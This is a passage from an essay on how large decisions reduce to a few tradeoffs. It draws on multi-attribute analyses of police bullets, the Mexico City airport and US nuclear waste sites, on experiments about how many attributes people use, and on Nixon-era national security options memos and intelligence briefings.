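The other five bullets are undominated but can't win on a weighted sum. For example, a hypothetical bullet might score 0.6 for stopping effectiveness and 0.4 for avoiding injury. None of the three winners beats it on both attributes. But with equal weights it totals 0.50 against the middle bullet's 0.57, and with a weight of 0.6 on stopping effectiveness it totals 0.52 against 0.60 for the most effective bullet. On a graph it lies below the straight line joining those two winners, so no weights can give it the highest total. A council that required at least 0.5 for stopping effectiveness and 0.3 for avoiding injury could reasonably have picked it. So some of the reduction from 80 bullets to three came from the decision to add up scores.

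The parties never agreed on weights. Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights, which led to a bullet with more stopping effectiveness than the one in use and less risk of injury. The city council and everyone else involved accepted it. Nobody had to give anything up compared with the old bullet, which probably made agreement much easier. Dawes reports only that the new bullet was less likely to injure than the chief's hollow-point, so the police may have given up some stopping effectiveness there.

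The weights could have mattered a great deal. By McClelland's figures, equal weights return at least 85 percent of the best value if a person's true weight on stopping effectiveness is below 0.6, but only 65 percent if it is 0.7.

"Equal" is also ambiguous. If each of the three original attributes gets a weight of 0.33, and injury and danger to bystanders have identical scores, the middle bullet ties with the least injurious one. If the council counts injury and danger to bystanders as one attribute, that attribute and stopping effectiveness each get 0.5, and the middle bullet wins. The ballistics could show that the two harms go together, but not how much weight the pair deserves.

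This case still strongly supports the claim. The policymakers named the attributes themselves, the experts rated a wide range of bullets, and any citizen could understand the remaining tradeoff. But the comparison covered only bullets, not rules about when officers should fire.

### An airport for Mexico City

In the early 1970s Mexico's Ministry of Public Works needed a strategy for the capital's airports for the rest of the century. Keeney (1973), in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, judged the possible strategies by six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and travel time to the airport.

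The number of strategies of this kind grows quickly because they unfold over time. Suppose a ministry could send each of four kinds of air traffic to either of two airports, and could change the arrangement at three dates. That makes twelve two-way choices and 2¹², or 4,096, strategies. The same six attributes can describe them all, so extra strategies mean more work for the planner but no new kinds of tradeoff for the ministry. If a simple sum fits the ministry's preferences, it needs only five exchange rates, one between cost and each of the other attributes.

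The forecasts were harder to simplify because the impacts were uncertain and would change over the decades. The analysts therefore adapted the attributes to cover effects over time. According to *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, they also assessed probability distributions and a *utility function*, which scores outcomes to reflect both tradeoffs and attitudes to risk.

The study shows that a short list of criteria can organise a very large set of plans. It is weaker evidence that nothing else mattered, because the evaluation started with those six criteria, which leave out air pollution, for example. The case may also be easier to analyse this way than most, since Keeney and Raiffa gave it a chapter in their textbook, *Airport Development for Mexico City*, partly because it let them demonstrate many of the book's techniques.

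### Where to bury nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites for an underground store of radioactive waste, then recommend three of them to the President for detailed study, which would include digging exploratory shafts. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, put the cost of this study at up to $1 billion a site.

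The five finalists had already passed years of screening. In one region, the search began with more than 500 salt domes on and off the Gulf Coast (Department of Energy, 1986). Government geologists ruled out the offshore domes, about half of the total, and kept 125 of the 263 on land. Limits on depth, width and competing uses reduced these to 11, and later rounds left three. Only one of the three, Richton Dome in Mississippi, was among the final five. Two other finalists, Yucca Mountain in Nevada and Hanford in Washington State, came from a separate search of federal land already used for nuclear work. The last two were salt beds in Deaf Smith County, Texas, and Davis Canyon, Utah.

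The department had first ranked the finalists by simple methods, which drew many objections from the public. It then did a formal analysis with 16 attributes. Two measured radioactive leakage after the store was sealed, one for the first 10,000 years and the other for the next 90,000. The remaining 14 covered the decades before sealing: eight kinds of death, three kinds of environmental damage, the effect on local communities, and the costs of building and running the store and of transporting the waste. Panels of specialists forecast the impacts. Four senior managers at the department set the tradeoffs. They valued preventing one worker's death at $1 million and preventing one death among the public at $4 million.

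These tradeoffs put all the effects before sealing into millions of dollars, where lower totals are better:

| Site | Deaths | Environment and communities | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

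Costs decide the ranking because they differ by up to $5,450 million between sites, while the twelve other attributes together make a difference of at most $158 million. Ranking the five sites only by the cost of building and running the store gives the same order as ranking them by the total. The order also stays the same if the value of preventing a death is 25 times as high.

Leakage over 100,000 years hardly affected the ranking, though most people would expect it to matter most. On a scale from 0 to 100, the sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99 for it, and it would change the order only if it received about 99.8 percent of the total weight. Leakage counted for little because the department forecast a very low rate at every finalist, not because it thought leakage unimportant. Screening partly explains this, since a search that rejects sites for poor geology tends to leave finalists that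 differ mainly in other ways.

The result therefore depends heavily on the leakage forecasts. Under the department's pessimistic assumptions, Yucca Mountain stays in first place only if leakage gets less than about 20 percent of the weight, and it drops out of the top three above about 35 percent. Those assumptions may be plausible, because the input that Saltelli says might be 10,000 times higher than assumed came from the safety model for this site.

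The department also explained some of its exclusions. It left out nonfatal injuries and illnesses because they would probably rise and fall with deaths. Including them would therefore be like putting a higher value on deaths, which didn't change the ranking. This is a good reason to drop an attribute, and readers can check it against the numbers.

### Cancelling attributes with even swaps

A principal can also narrow a choice like this one without setting general weights. In 1998 John Hammond (not the Hammond of the Denver study), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described a method called *even swaps*. The principal imagines changing one option to match its rival on one attribute, then decides what change on another attribute would exactly compensate. The imaginary option is worth the same as the real one, and the matched attribute can now be ignored. The principal repeats this step until one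 option dominates the other.

The table below applies the method to the two leading waste sites, using the department's forecasts for the years before sealing. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Attribute | Richton Dome | Yucca Mountain | Yucca Mountain after two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker deaths | 31 | 25 | 25 |
| Public deaths | 8.4 | 14.4 | **8.4** |
| Damage to scenery (0–6) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
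| Damage to historic sites (0–5) | 0.5 | 2 | **0.5** |
| Damage to wildlife (0–5) | 2.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Disruption of communities (0–4) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Costs ($ millions) | 9,970 | 8,900 | **8,927** |

Scenery doesn't affect the comparison because the two sites have the same score. Yucca Mountain would cause six more deaths among the public than Richton, mostly in traffic accidents, because the waste would have to travel farther. The managers value avoiding each death at $4 million, so they would find it equally good to have six fewer deaths at Yucca Mountain and pay $24 million more. A similar swap of about $3 million removes the difference in damage to historic sites. After these swaps, Yucca Mountain is at least as good as Richton on every criterion, so Richton can be eliminated.

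The managers don't even need exact prices. Yucca Mountain costs $1,070 million less, so it wins unless preventing those six deaths and sparing the historic sites is worth more than that. This is a decision of the kind the claim predicts, and it came from a comparison that began with 14 attributes. (Leakage after sealing slightly favours Richton and would need one more swap, which would be tiny unless leakage got nearly all the weight.)

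The even-swap method shows why a choice between plans with many effects can still involve only a few tradeoffs. Effects that are the same under every option can be ignored, even if there are thousands. Effects that differ take more work, because each swap needs someone who understands both attributes well enough to judge how much of one is worth a change in the other. Two plans that differed in hundreds of ways, with advantages on both sides, could need hundreds of swaps. Mistakes in those judgments would also build up in the cost row, where nobody could see them separately.

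### The sites that the government chose

The top three sites in the analysis were Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith. On May 28, 1986, the Energy Secretary announced that the President had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986). The government had chosen last-ranked Hanford over second-ranked Richton Dome.

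The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) explains why. Costs determined the ranking, but the siting guidelines put costs among the least important considerations, and the estimates were very rough. The analysts had also added up about 80 years of spending without discounting later payments. Discounting would lower the cost of every site, especially Hanford.

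The list of attributes makes a large difference to the top three:

| Attributes counted before sealing | Top three sites, in order |
|---|---|
| All 14 | Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith |
| All except costs | Hanford, Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith |
| Deaths only | Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon |

The middle row matches the government's choice. But the guidelines that played down costs also gave the most importance to leakage after sealing, which counts against Hanford. In the department's analysis, if costs are equal and leakage gets more than about 57 percent of the weight, Richton replaces Hanford in the top three. A weight isn't quite the same as importance, but the guidelines didn't clearly favour Hanford.

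The better argument for Hanford is that the government was choosing a set of sites. Three of the finalists were salt, Yucca Mountain was compressed volcanic ash and Hanford was basalt. The law required the Secretary to recommend different kinds of rock where practicable, because a flaw in salt might rule out every salt site. Diversity is a property of the set, so a method that scored sites one at a time had to leave it out. Including it simplifies the decision, because three different kinds of rock means Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one salt site, which leaves only the salt site to choose.

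Diversity can't explain why the government preferred Deaf Smith to Richton, since both are salt sites. Richton's total was $640 million better with costs included and $10 million worse without them. The Secretary argued that Deaf Smith was in the top three under most combinations of attributes, while Richton's position ranged from first to fourth. Of the eleven combinations the analysis reports, Deaf Smith is in the top three in ten and Richton in seven, but Richton ranks above Deaf Smith in seven of the eleven. Counting top-three places ignores how large the differences are, and the result depends on the choice of combinations to report.

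The tradeoffs came from four officials, and other people might have set them differently. In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle repeated the analysis of the years before sealing, keeping the department's ratings of the sites but using the values of 15 environmental studies students. The students cared much less about cost, and some couldn't name a maximum they would pay. With their values, the sites ranked, from best to worst, Richton, Deaf Smith, Yucca Mountain, Hanford and Davis Canyon. This would have changed the department's first choice but not its top three.

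In 1987 Congress amended the law, and the government then studied only Yucca Mountain. According to Weiner and Quiggle, no methodical analysis supported that decision, and it apparently rested on political feasibility alone, which was not among the department's 16 attributes.

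## Experiments on how many attributes people use

The Department of Energy had to score 16 attributes before it could show that costs decided its ranking of waste sites. People choosing on their own often get down to one or two considerations much faster because they never look at the others. Big decisions may therefore seem to reduce to a few tradeoffs only because people attend to too few considerations to notice how complicated the decisions are. If so, a planner's short summary could seem complete to a principal and still lead to the wrong plan.

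Asking people which attributes they used doesn't settle how many they used. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), describes six experiments from which Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people are unaware of what affects their judgments. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the number from the judgments themselves.

### Policy capturing

*Policy capturing* uses a person's ratings of many cases to infer how much weight they give each attribute. A researcher describes a series of cases using the same attributes, asks the person to rate each case, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the ratings. If an official rates 100 imaginary hospital sites, and the ratings fall steeply as the ambulance journey gets longer but hardly change with the number of beds, the regression gives most of the weight to the journey, even if the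 official believes that beds matter just as much.

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) used a related method with two stockbrokers, who rated the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors from Standard & Poor's reports. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the others, so a simple sum of the factors' separate effects would not have fully described their ratings.

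Most later studies modeled judgments as simple sums of the cues, and they usually found that a few cues accounted for the judgments. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) collects several medical examples. Twenty-six psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe haloperidol appeared to use, on average, 2.4 of the eight symptoms they saw. For 32 doctors prescribing lipid-lowering drugs, only four of 13 cues had a clear effect. Four experts on guidelines for treating depression appeared to use an average of 1.25 cues. People usually report using more cues than these regressions detect.

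These numbers, which seem to show that attention is very narrow, depend on how researchers count. Researchers usually count a cue as used only if its weight is statistically significant, meaning too large to be plausibly due to chance. For the same set of psychiatrists' judgments, the count is 2.4 symptoms under the common 5 percent standard and 1.0 under a 0.1 percent standard.

A cue can also fail the test because the person judged too few cases. In one of Beckstead's examples, a judge rates 30 cases with six cues, and one cue gets a weight of 0.267 with a standard error of 0.146. Their ratio of 1.83 falls short of the 2.07 needed for significance, so the researcher would count the cue as unused. But if the true weight were 0.267, a study of this size would fail to detect it 58 percent of the time. Ten more cases would probably have cut the standard error to about 0.122 and made the same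 weight significant. The depression experts judged only 20 cases each, so 1.25 is probably too low.

Erratic judges also appear to use fewer cues than consistent ones. Beckstead considers a study with 160 cases and 19 cues. If the other 18 cues explained 90 percent of the variation in a judge's ratings, the last cue would need to explain another 0.8 percent to count as used, compared with 3.9 percent if they explained 50 percent. A tired or careless official could therefore seem to have a simpler policy than a careful colleague, even if their weights for each cue matched.

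### Pigs on paper and in photographs

A 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau shows how much the count can change for the same experts. Seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of gilts, which are young female pigs, in two different ways. These are the results as Beckstead reports them:

| | Written descriptions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments by each expert | 128 | 16 (eight pigs, twice each) |
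| Characteristics | 11, varied independently | The same 11, as they occur together in real pigs |
| Average number counted as used | 10.1 | 0.9 |

Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to correlations among the characteristics. If two characteristics nearly always rise and fall together, regression can't show which one the expert is responding to, and neither may reach significance. The standard error of a characteristic's weight is proportional to 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that characteristic's variation that the others predict. If R² is 0.9, the standard error is about 3.2 times as large as it would be for an independent characteristic, and the researcher needs roughly ten times as many cases to get the same precision.

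Beckstead suspects that the small number of photographs explains more. When he calculated the size of each effect instead of its significance, many characteristics were more strongly related to the ratings in the photographs than on paper. Eight pigs are also too few to separate the effects of 11 characteristics. Under either explanation, the figure of 0.9 is poor evidence that an expert uses only one characteristic.

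The figure of 10.1 may instead be too high, because a written list draws attention to characteristics that a judge might skip at a livestock show. Still, the study shows that experts can take about ten familiar characteristics into account when each one provides separate information. A principal with long experience of hospitals might be able to consider a similar number in hospital plans, but the study gives less reason to expect this with attributes the principal has never judged.

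### Forty facts about a horse

If narrow attention is the problem, giving people more information may not help. The best-known test comes from a 1973 talk by Slovic, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces the passage describing it. Slovic and his colleagues recruited eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from charts of past performance. From a list of 88 variables on these charts, each expert chose the 5 that would be most useful, then the best 10, 20 and 40. The experts then predicted races using their own 5 variables, and again using their 10, 20 and 40.

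*Additional information*, an online chapter on decision making, gives some of the results for picking the winner:

| Variables | Winners picked correctly | Winners they expected to pick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | Over 30% |

Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked 10 percent of the winners. With five variables, the experts did better than chance and estimated their own accuracy realistically. Adding 35 more variables made them more confident but no more accurate.

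Individual results varied around the average. With more information, three of the eight became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. They were also less consistent when they had more variables to consider, changing their rankings more when they judged the same race a second time.

The sample was only eight people, and their confidence may have risen for another reason. The experts saw the variables in stages, so by the time they had all 40 they had also thought about the same race several times. But other studies found a similar pattern. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) report three in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. They suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the information. In an experiment by Oskamp, people answered questions about a psychological case study after reading each part of it. According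 to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they began with 26 percent of their answers correct and a confidence of 33 percent. As they read on, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and psychologists did no better than undergraduates.

The handicappers may have been unable to attend to more than five variables, or the other 35 may have contained little new information about who would win, as in the prediction contests where a few cues did as well as a full model. A statistical model fitted to the same races could help distinguish these explanations. If it predicted better with 40 variables than with five, the experts were failing to use available information; otherwise, five variables were probably enough for anyone. It is similarly unclear whether the problem lies in the forecaster or the evidence in Bogdan's experiment with language models, in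 which longer reasoning made one-off forecasts worse.

In both cases, reading a longer briefing may make a principal surer of a plan without improving the choice, so feeling well informed is weak evidence that the briefing covered what mattered.

### Objectives that people forget

Handicappers all want to pick the winner, but in most important choices people also have to work out what they want, and they can overlook much of it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision. The students then checked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30 and matched these to the ones they had already written down.

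| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students in the second study ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five percent had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 79 percent had left out at least one of their top five.

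Students in the internship study had less excuse for forgetting objectives, because they were looking for internships at the time, had a week to think, and got a reminder halfway through. They later rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 for importance and the ones they had missed at 6.8. They gave only 2.9 to an objective that the researchers had inserted as a check, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw.

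Executives did no better. One of the researchers interviewed 12 leaders of Seagate Software, a new company assembled from about a dozen acquisitions, and combined their answers into 39 objectives. The leaders agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted to achieve. On average, each had mentioned 14 of the 39, and only one had mentioned more than half.

These results fit the narrow-attention explanation well, but the lists mix attributes with drivers. One internship objective is "enhances my resume", which for many students is presumably a means to a better job. Bond and colleagues deliberately didn't separate means from ends, since the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. A student who remembered the job but forgot the resume may have left out nothing needed to compare internships. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence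 that forgetting objectives led to worse decisions. Forgetting the resume, for example, would not have affected the choice if every available internship would have enhanced it equally.

A planner could help with this kind of forgetting. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports later experiments and attributes the omissions to thinking too narrowly about the range of objectives and too shallowly within it. People listed more objectives, of similar quality, when they saw the names of categories. They also listed more when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. A few sample objectives, or a challenge without the warning, helped less. So before seeing any plans, a principal might do better to ask a planner for a broad set of categories than for a few examples.

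### Memory limits and the cost of attention

People leave attributes out partly because their memory is limited. George Miller observed in his 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* that people can hold about seven items in mind for immediate recall. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Even comparing two hospital sites on four attributes involves eight figures.

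The limit applies to *chunks*, groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one. An expert livestock judge may see a familiar type of animal where a beginner sees ten separate features. Writing things down also helps. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin advised Joseph Priestley to list the reasons for and against a choice in two columns over several days, then cross out reasons on opposite sides that seemed equal. This is close to the even swaps in the waste-site example. Memory limits are therefore better evidence about unaided choice than about what a principal can do with a good table and enough time.

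People without a table often save effort by using one attribute at a time. In Amos Tversky's theory of *elimination by aspects*, as Slovic and colleagues summarise it, people pick an attribute, with important ones more likely to be picked, and reject every option that is unsatisfactory on it. They then move on to another attribute. If the health authority began by rejecting any site with an ambulance journey over 15 minutes, only Station Road would remain and the decision would be easy. If it began instead by rejecting any site that would take more than five years to open, the decision would be just as easy, but only Airfield would remain.

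Economists have asked when it makes sense to ignore an attribute altogether. Xavier Gabaix's *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats attention as a quantity m that runs from 0, for ignoring an attribute, to 1, for taking full account of it. Let s be the attribute's stake, which is larger if the attribute varies a lot and should strongly affect the choice. Let κ be the cost of full attention. In a simple version of the model, the person chooses m to minimise:

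½s(1 − m)² + κm

The first term is the expected loss from too little attention, and the second is the penalty for attention. The best m is 1 − κ/s if s is greater than κ, and exactly zero if s is smaller.

For example, suppose κ is 1 and five attributes have stakes of 10, 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.2. The person should give the first three attention of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and ignore the other two. The expected loss from inattention is then 0.75, compared with 8.85 for ignoring all five. In this example, the person's attention is narrow and the decision itself is simple, because the two ignored attributes hardly matter.

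Christopher Sims's 2003 theory of *rational inattention* measures attention in bits of information. For a normally distributed quantity, one bit can halve the remaining uncertainty. If a person has only a few bits and must study independent attributes one by one, it is again best to use them where the stakes are highest and ignore the rest. But if the person can have any summary at all, the most efficient one describes the overall value of each option, and so draws on every attribute rather than a short list. A planner could provide that summary only if it already knew the principal's weights.

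In Gabaix's model, the person has to know roughly what is at stake before deciding what to ignore. Many of the business students didn't, since they had left out the objective they later ranked first. The stakes also change with the options, so skipping an attribute that barely differed among past plans can become a serious mistake when a new planner proposes plans that differ more on it.

### Measuring what narrow attention costs

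The two explanations predict different results when somebody judges a choice by all the attributes. If the decision was simple, a person who looked at only a few attributes will have lost little value and will usually make the same choice after seeing the rest. If the person's attention was too narrow, the loss may be large, and seeing the missing attributes should often change the choice. The simulations of left-out attributes found both small and large losses, depending on the options and the weights. They couldn't identify which attributes real people overlook.

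An experiment could measure how much value people lose when they choose without considering all their objectives. People would choose among real options without help, then use a master list to identify all their objectives and assign weights to them. The researcher would calculate the value lost and let them choose again. Bond and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which some people get help with their objectives before choosing. Some of the options would need to have conflicting attributes, because when all the attributes favor the same option, relying on almost any one of them leads to a good choice. One difficulty is that the weights would come from the same people whose attention to their objectives is in doubt.

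Tasks with a known right answer avoid this difficulty. In the ellipse experiment that Dawes reports, people's estimates were less accurate than an equally weighted sum of the same three visible features. Three features fit easily in memory, so people can lose accuracy in combining attributes even when there are few of them.

Choices between lotteries offer another check, because the payoffs and probabilities are known. In *Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk*, Seror (2026) analysed 686 people who each made between 500 and 700 such choices. He looked for the smallest mix of simple rules that could explain each person's choices, and found that the average person needed the equivalent of about 1.8 rules. This number could not have exceeded 2, because two of the ten rules amount to taking the option on the left and taking the option on the right, which together can explain any series of choices.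 The better evidence is that 64 percent of the participants relied on a few rules more heavily than they plausibly would have if they had chosen randomly between left and right.

The rule that did most to explain the choices compares only the most likely payoff of each lottery. Suppose one lottery pays $10 for certain and another pays $11 with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise nothing. The rule picks the second, which is worth $6.60 on average. Someone who chose this way would be ignoring the 40 percent chance of winning nothing, which matters a great deal here. In other pairs, the lottery with the better most likely payoff is also better on average, so using the rule doesn't lower the average payoff. Seror leaves open the question of when such rules are good.

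According to Bond and colleagues, a 1998 study by Paul Nutt found that firms often consider too few criteria when they evaluate strategies, and that using a wider set leads to better decisions. This supports the narrow-attention explanation, although well-run firms might consider more criteria and also make better decisions for other reasons.

A principal may not learn from experience which explanation is right. Slovic and colleagues point out that many decisions turn out much the same even if people misjudge what they want or what will happen, so these errors are hard to detect. A principal who has done well for years with short summaries may mostly have faced decisions where such errors made little difference.

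## How options memos and intelligence briefings narrow a choice

Presidents and chief executives rarely work through all the attributes of a decision themselves. Their staffs do most of that work and give them a short paper or a briefing. Many such papers from the Nixon years are now public, along with the drafts and minutes behind them, so readers can trace how officials narrowed a choice.

In the United States, this process is most formal in the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets the secretaries of state and defense and other senior officials. Under Dwight Eisenhower, a Planning Board of officials from the agencies drafted papers for the council. Henry Kissinger, who became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, criticizes this system in a memoir excerpted in Time's *Special Section*. He writes that Eisenhower deferred to a consensus among the agencies,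 and that a president who does this risks being able only to approve or reject one recommended course. This is a little unfair to the Planning Board, whose papers often set out the agencies' disagreements side by side. But according to The Harvard Crimson, Nixon dreaded receiving a single policy on which the agencies had already compromised, so the White House asked them for options instead.

Under the new procedure, a study memorandum set out what the agencies should examine. An interagency group then wrote a paper with options, a committee called the Review Group decided whether the paper was ready, and a decision memorandum announced the president's choice. The White House had ordered 28 studies by March 6, 1969, less than seven weeks after Nixon took office, according to a list from the Nixon Library. Nixon could hardly have read all the resulting reports closely.

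### From eleven issues to three headings

The 59th study was about chemical and biological weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told Kissinger on April 30 that he was increasingly concerned about these programs. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) assigned the study to an interagency group and asked for a report by September 5. The Defense Department was late with its part, and Kissinger extended the deadline by a month, according to the Office of the Historian's summary of the surviving documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report, *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), is dated October 15. It gives background, then presents the policy issues with options and the arguments for and against them.

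The Review Group met for 90 minutes on October 30. Its minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list 16 people, including officials from eight agencies. Kissinger noted that the paper had 11 issues and suggested grouping them under three headings: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and how the Geneva Protocol applied to tear gas and herbicides. (The Protocol is a 1925 treaty that in effect bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war.) The same three headings appear in the National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1969), so the White House staff had chosen them before the meeting.

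For biological weapons, Kissinger listed three options:

1. Keep a full capability, including lethal agents, for deterrence and retaliation, with the option of using them first.
2. Keep only incapacitants, which are meant to make people ill without killing them.
3. Keep only research and development, either for both offense and defense or for defense alone.

The officials raised at least ten considerations about these options. They asked how quickly the country could retaliate, whether nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, what the Soviet Union had, and whether an epidemic would spread beyond its target. They also discussed whether incapacitants would kill children and old people, how long it would take to restart production, whether defensive research required offensive agents, and whether inspectors could verify a ban. They considered the morality of striking first and the danger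 that a nuclear arms agreement would leave the Soviet Union with an unmatched biological arsenal.

Most of these are drivers, and there are fewer attributes behind them, perhaps national security, civilian deaths and relations with other countries. Kissinger ended the discussion of the options by asking the council whether to do offensive research at all and whether to keep production facilities. So far, this matches the claim that consequential decisions reduce to a few tradeoffs.

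The three headings made the paper look simpler than it was. Of the seven changes the group requested, one was the regrouping and two added issues for the president to consider: a British draft treaty on biological weapons, and whether to require his approval for the use of tear gas in conflicts other than Vietnam.

The revised report was 51 pages long. On November 17 Kissinger sent Nixon a memo for the next day's council meeting, with a paper called "Issues for Decision" that included his own recommendations. Such memos commonly end with lines marked "approve" and "disapprove" for the president to initial. A draft *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969) begins by stating that the president has considered the report and made his decisions. Its file name dates it to November 17. If that date is right, somebody wrote down the outcome before the council met. Staffs prepare drafts for the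 outcome they expect, so this doesn't prove that the meeting was a formality.

On November 25 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited biological research to defense. More than the pros and cons in the paper may have influenced him. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) describes a case study that traces the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

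The headings also affected the choice. Laird had objected from the start to the term "CBW" because it lumped two programs together, and separating them let Nixon give up one kind of weapon and keep the other. But toxins, poisons that living things produce, fit under either heading. Within weeks the press was reporting that the agencies disagreed over where toxins belonged, and Kissinger ordered another study in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*.

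The tear gas issue lasted even longer. In *Geneva Protocol*, a later memo to President Gerald Ford, Kissinger described the "basic question" as one about the military benefits of keeping the option to use tear gas and herbicides first. Ford had to weigh those benefits against the Protocol itself, which the Senate was unlikely to approve unless the administration changed its position. After more than five years of studies and agency papers, this part of the problem had come down to one tradeoff that a president could understand.

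### Staff, rivals and questions

The 1969 process depended on people who knew what Nixon would care about. According to the talking points, the White House science office might bring up the lack of presidential control over tear gas and herbicides. If it didn't, Kissinger should raise the matter himself because of its political and military implications. The tear gas question was on the list of changes by the end of the meeting. A staff that knew only the military side might have left it out.

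The process also depended on rivalry between agencies, each of which had a motive to look for mistakes in the others' claims and knew enough to find some. Ronald Spiers of the State Department, who chaired the group that drafted the paper, expected his department to oppose the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Chiefs' representative, Admiral Frank Vannoy, said they had asked for changes to balance the pros and cons better. Another State Department official replied that some of those changes would cause trouble for State. The CIA had added a qualification about the size of the Soviet chemical stockpile. Its representative agreed that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had a larger stockpile than NATO, but said nobody knew how much larger.

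Rivalry between agencies is less useful when they all lack the same information. The CIA official said that intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was ambiguous at best, and no other agency had anything much better.

Questioning clarified some of the short phrases. The Joint Chiefs considered the country's capability to retaliate with chemical weapons inadequate, so Kissinger asked what would be adequate. Vannoy said eight tons per division per day. Kissinger asked what that was for and was told it was to destroy the Warsaw Pact's forces. A president who read only that the capability was "inadequate" might have pictured something much more modest. Kissinger later said that any sensible definition of "adequate" would have to account for nuclear weapons, and the group asked for a definition in the next draft.

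Nixon was not in the room, however. He benefited from these questions only because Kissinger asked roughly what Nixon would have asked and the revised paper included the answers.

### The daily brief and the six-page memo

The President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence for the president and a few senior officials, is meant to inform, so unlike an options memo it doesn't end with a set of options. It narrows a choice mostly through the selection of topics. The Cipher Brief traces it to a 1961 checklist for John F. Kennedy and dates the Daily Brief itself to 1964.

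In 1970 the defense analyst Andrew Marshall reviewed the President's Daily Brief for Kissinger. He believed that its topics were chosen largely for timeliness, judged by coverage in *The New York Times* and the rest of the press. *An Intimate Look at the President’s Daily Brief (1970)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2007) reports that Marshall also mentioned a widespread suspicion that Nixon never read it. Choosing topics this way is a poor use of secret intelligence, since a president will probably hear about what is in the newspapers anyway.

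The rules for intelligence analysis became stricter after inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the mistaken reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A law incorporating the findings of both inquiries led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (Belfer Center, 2024). The directive's current text is *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), with later amendments.

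Under one of the nine "tradecraft" standards for US intelligence analysts, they are to put a clear main message first, which encourages a short answer. Several other standards are meant to keep that answer from misleading readers. Analysts have to state the assumptions their argument depends on and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations, identify signs that would change their judgment, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

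The directive also defines words for probability as numerical ranges. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, for example, and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. This is much better than leaving readers to guess, but a range that is harmless for one event can leave wide uncertainty about a plan with several steps. Suppose a plan works only if three independent things happen, and analysts correctly call each of them likely. The chance that all three happen could be as low as 17 percent (0.55³) or as high as 51 percent (0.8³). In the directive's terms, the plan could be anything from "very unlikely" to work to a "roughly even chance".

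These standards cover only part of what a principal needs. They require alternative explanations and forecasts, but not alternative courses of action. Analysts must address critical gaps in their information, but they don't have to list what they cut for length.

In a 2018 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Jeff Bezos wrote that the company's managers write six-page prose memos instead of presenting slides. He thought a really good one probably took a week or more to write. Everyone at the meeting reads the memo in silence before the discussion starts. This solves the problem that Marshall noticed, because people have at least looked at the document before they talk about it. Prose also makes it harder to hide a missing step in an argument than bullet points do. But a memo usually comes from a team that wants its proposal to go ahead, so much depends on whether someone else at the meeting knows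 enough to challenge it.

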